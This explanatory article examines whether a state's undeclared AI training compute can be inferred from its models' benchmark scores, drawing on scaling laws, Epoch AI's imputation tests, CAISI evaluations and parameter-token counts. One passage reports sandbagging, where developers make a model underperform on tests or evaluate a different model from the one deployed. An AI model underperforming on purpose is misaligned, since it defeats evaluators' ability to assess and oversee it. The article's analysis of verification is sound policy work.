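# Inferring undeclared AI training from a state's observed model capabilities

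## The inference and the terms it uses

Inferring undeclared AI training from observed model capabilities is a proposed way of checking what a state reports about its AI development. An agreement to limit advanced AI might require each state to declare how much computation its developers use to train models. Other states could then test its models and judge whether the declared amount was enough to produce them. The method appeals mainly because it needs no inspectors or access to data centres. No treaty with such declarations is in force, so the example here is invented.

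Suppose a state declares that its largest training run used 10^25 arithmetic operations. Some months later, one of its laboratories releases a model that outside testers find performs about as well as foreign models trained with 10^26. The state may have hidden nine-tenths of the computation, or the laboratory may have found a way to do the same job with a tenth of it, or copied much of the result from a foreign model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), cites an estimate that 10^25 operations cost roughly 7 million dollars. At that rate the hidden computation would have cost about 63 million dollars, which a state could afford. The study also reports that the computation used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a tenfold gap equals about a year and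 a half of growth.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Declared compute is the training compute that a developer or state reports to a treaty body, to a regulator or in a technical paper.

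A language model consists largely of parameters, numerical values that training adjusts step by step. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During pre-training, the long first stage, the model predicts the next token over a very large body of text, and its errors determine how the parameters change. The compute for this stage grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, called the active parameters, so a very large model can still take relatively little compute to train. If the developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download, the model has open weights, and outsiders can run it on their own machines and count its parameters.

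After pre-training, developers use post-training to make the model follow instructions or reason through problems, by showing it good answers or rewarding successful ones. This used to take relatively little compute. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, Erben and colleagues estimate that training on example answers took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, around one per cent of the 3.8 × 10^25 used for pre-training. For R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, they put the post-training share at about 20 per cent.

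Any such figure depends on which computation is counted. The final training run is the run that produces the released model. Development compute is all the computation a developer uses to produce that model, including experiments, failed runs and generating synthetic data. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators count the operations that directly update the deployed model's parameters, together with any computation that produces training material tailored to the model's current state. They would exclude the computation used to generate general-purpose synthetic data, which a developer could reuse for other models.

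Two honest parties with different counting rules could easily accuse each other of cheating. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that learned from games against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and about 10^11 to train on it. Including the self-play, as the JRC study's rule does, makes the total several hundred times larger. Repeated operations cause a smaller discrepancy. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so the hardware may have performed 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a run with a declared size of 10^25.

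### The argument in numbered premises

The suspicion in the invented case rests on five premises:

1. The model has capability C.
2. With known methods, C needs at least E FLOP of training compute.
3. The developer's methods are at most k times as efficient as the known ones.
4. The developer did not take the capability from another developer's model.
5. The declared compute is below E/k.

Therefore some training went undeclared.

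The argument is more or less valid. If premises (1) to (4) hold, the developer must have used at least E/k, and a declaration below that figure is incomplete. In the example, E is 10^26 and the declared compute is 10^25, so premise (5) holds as long as k is below 10. If k is 3, the developer needed at least 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and at least 2.3 × 10^25 is missing from the declaration, but if k is 10, nothing need be missing. The accusation therefore depends on the claim that nobody at the laboratory found, or combined, improvements that cut the compute needed by a factor of ten.

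The inference gets weaker once E is uncertain too, as any such estimate is. If the true minimum might be a third of the observers' figure, and the developer might be three times as efficient as its rivals, then the compute it must have used falls to about 1.1 × 10^25, barely above the declaration. These two modest allowances remove nearly all of the tenfold gap.

Most of the difficulty is in wording the premises. C has to be a broad capability, because developers can raise a score on one test with very little compute. Erben and colleagues cite work in which a 1.3-billion-parameter model went from 45 to 68 per cent on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, with extra compute equal to about 2 per cent of that used in its original training. Observers who inferred much more training compute from that jump would have been badly wrong. C also has to refer to performance at a comparable level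 of compute per answer, because many current models do better when they use more compute to compose an answer, and none of that is training compute.

The words "at least" make premise (2) hard to establish. Observers would normally get E from a compute-to-capability estimate, which infers a model's training compute from its performance. They fit such an estimate to past models, so it gives the compute that developers typically used, not the minimum needed. Some models will reach the same performance with less compute, even when nobody is hiding anything.

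Premise (3) concerns algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods and data that let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. Publicly known progress lowers E, while progress that one laboratory keeps to itself is counted in k. An observer who uses last year's value of E will mistake a year of public research for either a private advance or concealment, so any value of E should be dated.

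Premise (4) excludes copying. A developer might copy by continuing training from someone else's open weights, stealing weights that were never public, or using distillation, which is training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). In each case the capability did take a lot of compute, but another developer supplied much of it. Premise (5) compares two numbers, which need to count the same kinds of compute. If E includes self-play or synthetic data and the declaration leaves them out, the gap may come entirely from that difference in counting.

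Even when all five premises hold, the conclusion gives only a lower bound on the missing compute. It doesn't show where the training took place or whether anyone meant to deceive.

### The converse

A state that wanted reassurance would make the reverse inference, that there has been no undeclared training because no model from the other side looks surprisingly capable for its declared compute. This requires a premise beyond those above, that every model is on view. A withheld model, one that exists and may be in use but that its developer has not released or shown, does not appear in anyone's test results.

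That extra premise is hard to defend in the cases that matter most. Scher and Thiergart, who write about agreements between rival governments, think that frontier models in such a setting would probably run only inside the organisations that built them, with publicly available capabilities lagging behind. They expect wide economic or military use of a powerful system to be noticeable in some cases, but say that its use for AI development and cyber operations may be difficult to detect. A state might want a secret model for those same uses.

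An observer with access to every model would also need to see what each one can do. Erben and colleagues note that developers can design or prompt a model to underperform on tests, a practice known as sandbagging, and that the model under evaluation may differ from the one in use. Even full disclosure would miss some violators. A state that breaks the agreement by secretly using 10^26 FLOP may use it so inefficiently that the resulting model appears to have been trained with only 10^25.

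### Four meanings of "undeclared"

Undeclared training is training that a state should have reported and did not. People use the word "undeclared" for at least four situations, and capability evidence is much more relevant to some of them than to others.

- **An under-reported run.** The state lists the run but gives too low a figure. The released model is the product of that run, so its capability bears directly on whether the figure is credible. This is the invented case.
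- **An unreported run.** The run appears in no declaration at all. Capability is relevant only if the resulting model, or a model derived from it, comes into view. A state might release the product of a secret run under the name of a smaller declared one, and outside testers could not tell that from an under-reported run.
- **Unreported experiments.** Whether this is a violation depends on the counting rule. Under the rule in the JRC study, trial runs that never touch the deployed model's parameters fall outside the total. Capability is a poor guide to them in any case, because what experiments buy is a better recipe, and a better recipe enters the argument as a larger k. A laboratory could spend 10^26 FLOP on experiments, train its final model with 10^25, declare the final run truthfully and still astonish everyone.
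- **Unreported chips.** A state may own hardware that it has not listed. The chips could be idle, or busy serving customers, and no model's test scores would reveal them. Even a sound inference to undeclared training shows only that some chips did the work, and they may all stand in declared data centres.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for hardware in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. They use "declared" to mean self-reported, and they split the search for undeclared use into two tasks. The first is to account for everything that known AI data centres do, and the second is to make sure that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. An under-reported training run falls under the first task even if the state has listed every chip it owns.

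Evidence that export controls were broken does not by itself show that a state conducted undeclared training, or vice versa. A state can accurately declare chips that reached it in breach of another government's export rules, and it can carry out an undeclared run entirely on chips it bought legally.

### Who has proposed the method

Domestic laws already set compute thresholds, and they rely on developers to report their own compute. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will. California's SB 53 also uses training FLOP to define a frontier model. Erben and colleagues suggest that the EU regulator ask for two separate estimates, one based on the hardware and its hours of use and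 the other on the model's parameters, and treat a difference of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. They concede that this comparison would not detect fraudulent reporting. Checking the reported compute directly would require access to the hardware.

In a single paragraph headed "Verification based on observed performance", Erben and colleagues discuss performance as a source of information that the provider does not have to supply. Scaling laws, fitted to many training runs, predict that a model's error in guessing text falls smoothly as model size, data and pre-training compute rise. That error in turn predicts benchmark scores. Working backwards from benchmark scores gives an estimate of pre-training compute without any sensitive technical information. Erben and colleagues write that "in theory" a regulator could use this method for both of the problems they identify, under-reported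 compute and undeclared models. Their example is a spot check on models whose reported compute is clearly below the threshold.

The study's summary recommends only that models performing unusually well for their reported compute should "trigger further investigation". That is a sensible use of the result, but it depends on having the power to investigate. The EU regulator can demand documents from a company it suspects, whereas a government that suspects a rival state has no such power unless a treaty provides it. Outside experts wrote the study, and the Commission has not adopted it as its position.

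Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), writing in a personal capacity, do consider rival states. Their aids to model evaluation include "external deployment monitoring", which means inferring the approximate capability of the AI systems that a country has deployed, from their economic effects, from the state of automation or by interacting with them. They rate its feasibility as medium and estimate that it would take one to three years to design and implement. A medium rating means that the mechanism needs some technical innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. The rating assumes political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they report low confidence in most of their ratings. For models that a state uses only internally, they suggest espionage and human sources instead.

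Their proposal also covers less of the argument than the JRC study does, since it would supply only premise (1), a judgement of what the other side's models can do. The other four premises are needed to infer an amount of training compute from that judgement, and a false declaration from that amount.

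## Estimating training compute from benchmark scores

Premise (2) requires an estimate of the least training compute that could have produced the observed capability. Observers without access to the developer's data centres would usually base this estimate on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that testers can score. They would work backwards along the chain that Erben and colleagues describe, inferring the model's error in predicting text from its score, and then compute from that error. Both relationships are fairly consistent among models of different sizes that one developer builds to the same recipe. A treaty would have to apply them across developers, where they are much less consistent.

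### From compute to loss

A model's test loss measures how badly it predicts text that it did not see in training. The best-known formula for it comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced DeepMind's language model Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L₀ (E in the original) is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because natural text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by stopping after D tokens. The researchers chose A, B, α, β and L₀ to match the final losses of many training runs. Training compute, F, is roughly 6ND, so more compute allows a larger N, a larger D or both. As compute grows, the loss falls towards L₀ more and more slowly.

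A loss on its own doesn't determine F, because a small model trained on a lot of data can reach the same loss as a large model trained on less. One of these combinations needs the least compute, and that amount is the formula's closest equivalent to the "at least" in premise (2). Developers don't always find that combination. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had 70 billion and about four times the training data, and both took the same number of operations to train. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions on 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0 per cent and Chinchilla 67.6. Anyone who had used Gopher to estimate the compute needed for a score of 67.6 would have overestimated Chinchilla's compute, even though its developer had hidden nothing.

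The formula is also least reliable for the most capable models, which an inspector would most need to assess. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula's forecasts of larger runs' loss from smaller runs, and found that the forecasts got worse as the gap in compute widened. A rival's best model will often lie at or beyond the top of the range for which outsiders know anyone's compute, so estimating its compute would require the same kind of extrapolation.

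### From loss to a score, and back again

Researchers describe the step from loss to benchmark score with a different curve, an S-shaped one called a sigmoid. A score can't fall below zero or rise above 100 per cent, so as compute grows it stays low at first, then climbs, then flattens near the top. For this step, Erben and colleagues rely on David Owen's *How Predictable is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024). *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) notes that Owen fitted his curves to public models from many families, even though some families need more compute than others for the same result.

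Outsiders usually can't measure the loss of a closed model, so they skip it and fit scores straight against compute:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = p + q · log₁₀F

Here y is the score as a fraction, the left-hand side is its log-odds, and p and q are constants for one benchmark. Solving for F gives the compute-to-capability estimate:

log₁₀F = (ln(y / (1 − y)) − p) / q

The slope q determines how much additional compute a one-point gain in score implies. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) reports that accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rises by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, a lead of 3 points corresponds to 10^(3/12), or 1.8 times the compute, and a lead of 6 points to 3.2 times. Two models that most users would struggle to tell apart can therefore differ threefold in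 estimated compute. On the hardest problems of MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark, accuracy rises by about 17 points per tenfold increase, but the trend is much noisier.

A score can't keep rising by 12 points with every tenfold increase in training compute, so each further point takes a larger proportional increase as the score nears its maximum. On a hypothetical test where guessing earns nothing, a curve that rises by 12 points per tenfold increase at the halfway mark has q = 0.48. A 3-point lead on this test translates into compute as follows.

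| Lower score | Higher score | Multiple of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 1.8 |
| 80% | 83% | 2.6 |
| 90% | 93% | 6.5 |
| 95% | 98% | 94 |

The tenfold gap in the invented case would be worth 12 points to a model scoring around 50 per cent. To a model at 95 per cent it would be worth less than 2, which is about the size of ordinary measurement error. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent on GPQA Diamond with a standard error of 2.0 points. On the imaginary curve, the range from one standard error below that score to one above covers a twelvefold range of compute. (GPQA is multiple-choice, so guessing earns about 25 per cent and the upper part of its curve is steeper. Allowing for that brings the range down to about sevenfold, which is still hopeless.)

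### Pooling many benchmarks

One remedy is to use many benchmarks at once, so that some are always in their informative middle range. Ruan and colleagues did this for 77 openly available models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that share a recipe and differ mainly in size, such as the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture most of the differences between models. The first component, roughly an average of all the tests, captured nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97 per cent. This gives some support to premise (1), because it suggests that a broad capability C exists and that testers can measure it.

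Within each family the first component also rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute, with an R² above 0.9, meaning that compute accounted for more than nine-tenths of the variation. But each family had its own line. The same capability therefore corresponds to one amount of compute for Llama 2 and another for a family with better data. To put all the models on one scale, Ruan and colleagues ask how much compute a model in a chosen reference family would need in order to match the model in question:

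log F̄ = (P − b) / w

P is the model's capability on the task of interest, w and b are the slope and intercept of the reference family's line, and F̄ is the result. With Llama 2 as the reference, F̄ is a number of "Llama 2 FLOP". F̄ is a good measure of capability, but it is a mistake to treat it as the compute that the model's own developer used, as the accusation against the invented state does.

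To test forecasting, they fitted their curves to 47 models with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. Predictions from the capability components were accurate, but predictions from training compute were much worse, probably because the same amount of compute produces different capabilities in different model families. Scores are therefore also a poor guide to training compute across families.

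The most widely used composite is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI. Its method appears in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). They assume that each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty d, and that

score = σ(m(C − d))

where σ is the sigmoid and m describes how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Ho and colleagues solved for all the values together, using 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can end up on the same scale without ever having taken the same test, as long as other models link their tests. Training compute plays no part in the fit, so the index is not circular when someone later compares it with compute.

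For that comparison, Ho and colleagues use a second equation, C = s · ln F + b, where C is capability, F is training compute, b is the quality of the methods and s is the gain from more compute with the methods held fixed. If two models' methods are equally good, a difference in capability of ΔC should mean that their compute differs by a factor of exp(ΔC/s). However, Ho and colleagues could estimate s for only three model families, all of them versions of Llama and each with four models. They got 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, with an average of 0.168. For a lead of 0.3 units, about one and a half times the gap between the original GPT-4 and the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average value implies a 6-fold difference in compute, while 0.20 implies 4.5-fold and 0.12 implies 12-fold. Pooling benchmarks removes much of the ceiling problem, but the conversion from capability to compute still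 rests on twelve models from one company.

A single score also doesn't show which capabilities each developer prioritises. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on a software engineering benchmark and worse on an image-understanding benchmark, while Google's Gemini models did better on the image benchmark. A developer that specialises in skills the index weights heavily will appear to have used more compute than it did.

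### Epoch AI's estimates for undisclosed models

Epoch AI has used this method in practice, though under favorable conditions, to help list all publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Many developers had disclosed too little to calculate compute directly, so for some of these models Epoch estimated it from benchmark scores, which it calls imputation. It collected results on benchmarks such as MMLU and GPQA and fitted a sigmoid for each benchmark to models whose compute it knew. For each model with undisclosed compute, it then read off the compute that corresponded to each score and took the median. It excluded reference models that were less efficient than Meta's Llama 3 family, because the models with undisclosed compute were probably more efficient than that and including older training recipes would have pushed the estimates up.

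Epoch's imputation from benchmark scores gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o, 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5, 1.6 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 3.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Epoch combined the imputed value with what it knew about Google's hardware to get 5.0 × 10^25. Training cost provides a crude check on the Claude estimate. At the 7 million dollars per 10^25 operations that the JRC study cites, training would have cost about 25 million dollars, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said it cost a few tens of millions.

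Epoch also tested the procedure by removing a model with known compute, fitting the curves to the rest and estimating the one it had removed. These are its results for single models:

| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
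| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |

Across all the data points, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. A tenfold discrepancy like the one in the hypothetical case lies well outside that interval, so for models of this generation it would have been worth investigating.

The individual errors are less reassuring. An inspector using this method would have estimated V2's training compute at more than four times the real figure, simply because DeepSeek was efficient. Qwen2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is below the EU's 10^25 threshold but has an estimate above it, so a spot check of the kind that Erben and colleagues describe would have raised a false alarm. The "known" values are also only as good as the developers' disclosures. Outsiders can count an open model's parameters, but they generally have to trust the developer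 on the number of training tokens. Testing whether scores can expose false declarations therefore means assuming that the declarations used to build the method were true.

Epoch AI's list labels imputed figures "Low-precision", between "High-precision" and "Speculative". Its wider database of AI models has its own labels, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* page defines as 90 per cent intervals. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of about 30. Epoch AI's description of the database says that a Speculative figure may rest on reported benchmark scores, among other things. An estimate from scores alone can therefore carry the 30-fold margin, far wider than the 2.2-fold average error. The 2.2-fold figure comes from a test in which the missing model resembled the ones that remained, and an observer can't assume that a secretive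 rival's model does.

Epoch AI also recommends combining the benchmark estimate with whatever else is known about the developer's computing resources, and leaving imputed values out of any study of how compute relates to scores. Otherwise, the study would treat earlier estimates as evidence. Both recommendations would apply to any treaty body.

### Training after pre-training, and computation at answer time

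Epoch did not impute compute for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and Epoch thought their scores might relate differently to training compute. It also did not impute compute for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because that model came out later than its reference models and better methods would have inflated the estimate. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that scaling remains the dominant source of progress at the frontier, but it also leaves out reasoning models because its data don't capture the compute they use while reasoning. The best evidence for the link between compute and scores therefore comes from non-reasoning models, which are no longer the most capable.

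Developers began to use reinforcement learning on a large scale after pre-training, rewarding the model for correct solutions, and to let models use much more computation on each answer. In a post written with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, which it believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o. The score on GPQA Diamond rose from 48 to 77 per cent, and on the hardest MATH problems from 50 to 95 per cent. At Denain's rate of 12 points per tenfold increase in training compute, the GPQA gain alone would imply about 260 times the compute. Epoch guesses that the reasoning training took less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's pre-training. If OpenAI had used that extra tenth for more pre-training instead, the gain at the same rate would have been about half a point.

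Some of that jump came from longer answers, and outsiders can't easily separate their effect from that of training, because training teaches a model to use the extra time. DeepSeek disclosed more about R1-Zero, which makes it a cleaner case in one respect. During 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent, using about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

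Testers can at least control how much computation a model uses per answer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends plotting scores over a range of budgets, because a single budget may capture nearly all of a model's ability on one benchmark but miss substantial gains on another. Newer models often reach their higher scores only with larger budgets. How testers divide the budget also matters, because many parallel attempts help far more on some benchmarks than on others. An observer who tests an older domestic model and a newer foreign one at the same small budget could easily underestimate the foreign one. Giving only the foreign model a large budget would lead the observer to overestimate it instead. Access to tools also affects scores, and OpenAI's o3 does markedly better with tools without any further training.

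### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The hardest case for premise (2) is OpenAI's successive flagship models GPT-4.5, released early in 2025, and GPT-5, released that August. GPT-5 was clearly better on most tests, but OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI has not published either compute figure, so this is an estimate, but Epoch is fairly confident that GPT-5's was lower.

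Inferring GPT-5's training compute from the capability index of Ho and colleagues would probably have produced a large overestimate. The index gives GPT-4.5 a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. Dividing the difference of 0.56 by the average slope of 0.168 and taking the exponential gives 28. With methods held fixed, GPT-5 should therefore have taken 28 times the training compute of GPT-4.5, or between 16 and 106 times using the slopes of the individual Llama families. The true ratio was probably below one. If GPT-5 had been a foreign model and its developer had honestly declared the final training run, an inspector using this method would have had what looked like overwhelming evidence of a violation.

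Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI found a more efficient way to use its compute. Until about September 2024, most developers used around a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The new reasoning methods made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch's illustration, pre-training spending falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training spending stays at $2 million. Epoch calls the factor of ten a rough estimate from limited data and says it varies with the benchmark. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken experiments and time that OpenAI did not have.

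A defender of the method could consistently treat the new recipe as a private advance, which would assign the whole gap to k, the efficiency factor of premise (3), and leave premise (2) intact. But k would then have had to exceed 28 within about half a year, relative to the same company's previous model, and nobody setting a plausible limit on k beforehand would have set it that high. Part of the gap also comes from comparing a model that reasons at length with one that doesn't.

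Epoch estimates, from projections reported by the news outlet The Information, that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute grew from about 5 billion dollars in 2024 to about 9 billion in 2025. The total effort behind GPT-5, unlike its final training run, was probably larger than that behind GPT-4.5. If a treaty counted development compute, the observers would have been right to suspect an increase, though an increase of less than twofold is far less than 28-fold.

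This loss of accuracy may be partly temporary. Reasoning training was so productive because developers had barely used it, and Epoch AI expected in 2025 that its rapid growth could not last much beyond a year and that OpenAI would return to larger training runs. Once all developers use reasoning training, observers could fit new curves to reasoning models and recover some of the old accuracy, but they would need reasoning models with known compute. When Erben and colleagues wrote their study, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about how it trained such models and divided the compute. Using that information to check Chinese declarations would mean relying on a Chinese developer's own account of its training.

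### What governments have measured

Published scores are a weak basis for estimating training compute, because developers choose which tests to report and how to run them. A few governments have begun to test foreign models themselves. The United States does so through CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2025, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models and reported that they lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. It has since evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

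CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cyber operations, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of them were not public, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained on their questions. CAISI committed to the benchmarks in advance, ran the open weights on cloud servers it controlled, and gave every model the same token budget and supporting software. It then combined the results using item response theory, which examiners use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. The equation is close to that of Ho and colleagues, except that it works on individual questions. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier and performed much like GPT-5. On the results DeepSeek chose to publish, the model looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old.

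The choice of tests made a large difference. DeepSeek may have picked benchmarks that suited its model, or trained it on a lot of material resembling the public ones. Either way, the published scores would have inflated a compute estimate. The same results also show the ceiling effect. On three mathematics benchmarks, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100, so the two look almost equal on mathematics alone. On CAISI's combined scale they are 460 points apart, which means GPT-5.5 has more than ten times the odds of solving a given task.

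An estimate of training compute can depend heavily on the subject the benchmark tests. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and GPT-5 scored 89.8. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Kimi scored 40.0 per cent and GPT-5 scored 73.5. An estimate based on MMLU-Pro would put the two models about level in compute, while one based on Cybench would put Kimi far behind.

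Small choices in the test procedure can also change a score by several points. GLM-5.2's three mathematics scores were all above 95 when CAISI used a prompt recommended by the developer, Z.ai, a few lines that tell the model how to lay out its answer. Without the prompt, the scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent. On the imaginary curve from earlier, a drop from 98 to 93 per cent corresponds to about five hundred times less training compute, even though only the prompt has changed.

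Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) joined CAISI for a narrower evaluation of Kimi K3, Moonshot's later open-weight model, which tested its offensive cyber skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 did far worse than the leading American models but better than GLM-5.2. K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, which describes the assessment as preliminary. A government can use results like these to judge what an adversary could do with the model, but they are a poor basis for a compute estimate, which needs a broad measure of capability.

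CAISI's reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and K2 Thinking contain no estimate of training compute. They supply a careful version of premise (1), but anyone estimating compute from them would have to add premise (2). The V4 Pro results suggest that this would be difficult, because CAISI found the model similar to both GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, and GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap model of 2026. GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 on the combined scale, and V4 Pro scored 800. An observer who wanted to infer DeepSeek's compute from that of an equally capable American model would have to choose between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 mini, and OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute of either.

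## Estimating training compute from the model's size and data

Observers can also estimate training compute from the model itself, without considering how well it performs. If they know how many parameters it has and how many tokens it processed in training, they can calculate how many operations training took. This avoids most of the difficulty with premises (2) and (3), because the calculation gives the compute the developer actually used, even if it had a more efficient recipe like GPT-5's. The main challenge is obtaining the parameter and token counts.

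### Six operations per parameter per token

Nearly every parameter in a language model is a weight, a number that multiplies a signal on its way from one layer to the next. When a token passes forward through the model, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs about 2N operations for a model with N parameters. A backward pass then works out how to correct the weights. It needs two results for each weight: how the error depends on the weight itself, and how it depends on the signal that came in, which the layer before needs for its own correction. Each result takes another multiplication and addition, so the backward pass costs about 4N. That makes 6N per token, and over D tokens

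F ≈ 6ND

Text that the model processes twice counts twice in D. For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of active parameters.

This simple rule is surprisingly accurate. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues compare this with a detailed calculation that gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 per cent. Most of what the rule leaves out is attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones, which takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. Llama's training texts were mostly about 8,000 tokens long, and only about 5 per cent of training used texts of 131,000 tokens. A model trained mainly on very long texts would need the detailed calculation.

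Reinforcement learning has to be counted separately because the model must generate answers before training can reward them, and each generated token takes about 2N operations even if it never leads to an update. The total still covers only the runs entered into the formula, so it omits experiments and abandoned models, which N and D don't reflect.

### Kimi K3

If a model's weights are public, analysts can count its parameters (N) directly. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). Its layers contain 896 experts, which are separate blocks of parameters, and each token goes through 16 of them, plus two that every token uses. Tim Rots (2026) rebuilt the architecture in code from the report and got 104.108 billion active parameters, compared with the report's more precise figure of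 104.2 billion. Training compute depends on the active count, so using the total by mistake would make the estimate about 27 times too high.

The weights contain no similar record of D. Kimi's launch post (2026), Kimi's model card and the technical report's abstract give no token count, and NVIDIA's page for the model lists the size of its text training data as "Undisclosed". Moonshot's statements about earlier models are the best guide. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 15.5 trillion tokens for that model's pre-training. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Moonshot made K2.5 by training the K2 base model on about another 15 trillion. If K3's training data was about the size of K2's or K2.5's, the rule gives the following estimates.

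| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion, stated | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 billion | about 30.5 trillion, stated in two parts | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3, low guess | 104 billion | 15 trillion | 9.4 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3, high guess | 104 billion | 30 trillion | 1.9 × 10^25 |

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the most important legal one, falls between the two guesses. K3's pre-training would cross it at 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than K2 was trained on. Even on the low guess, the total would exceed the threshold if post-training added 7 per cent, far less than it added for DeepSeek's R1. So outsiders can't tell whether K3 is above the threshold, even though they know its size to within a tenth of a per cent.

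An observer might hope to recover D from the weights by measuring the model's loss and solving the Chinchilla formula for the number of tokens. Unfortunately, the loss barely changes at this scale. With the constants that the Chinchilla researchers fitted, a model with 104 billion parameters has a loss of about 1.85 after 15 trillion tokens and 1.83 after 30 trillion. The observer would have to detect a difference of less than 1 per cent, when cleaner data or another way of dividing text into tokens could easily change the loss by more. (The formula also describes models that use all their parameters on every token, which K3 does not.)

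The weights also don't show how the model reached its present size. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model of about 100 billion parameters from the Korean company Upstage, which the developers expect to enlarge to about 200 billion by adding layers. An estimate based on the larger size and only the tokens used after the enlargement would leave out the compute from the original run, while one that applied the larger size to all the tokens would be too high.

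### Models behind an interface

Many of the most capable models have no public weights. Users send text to the developer's servers and get text back, so N is as secret as D. Researchers have found ways to estimate N from outside, but these methods usually measure a related quantity, and converting that to a parameter count requires further assumptions.

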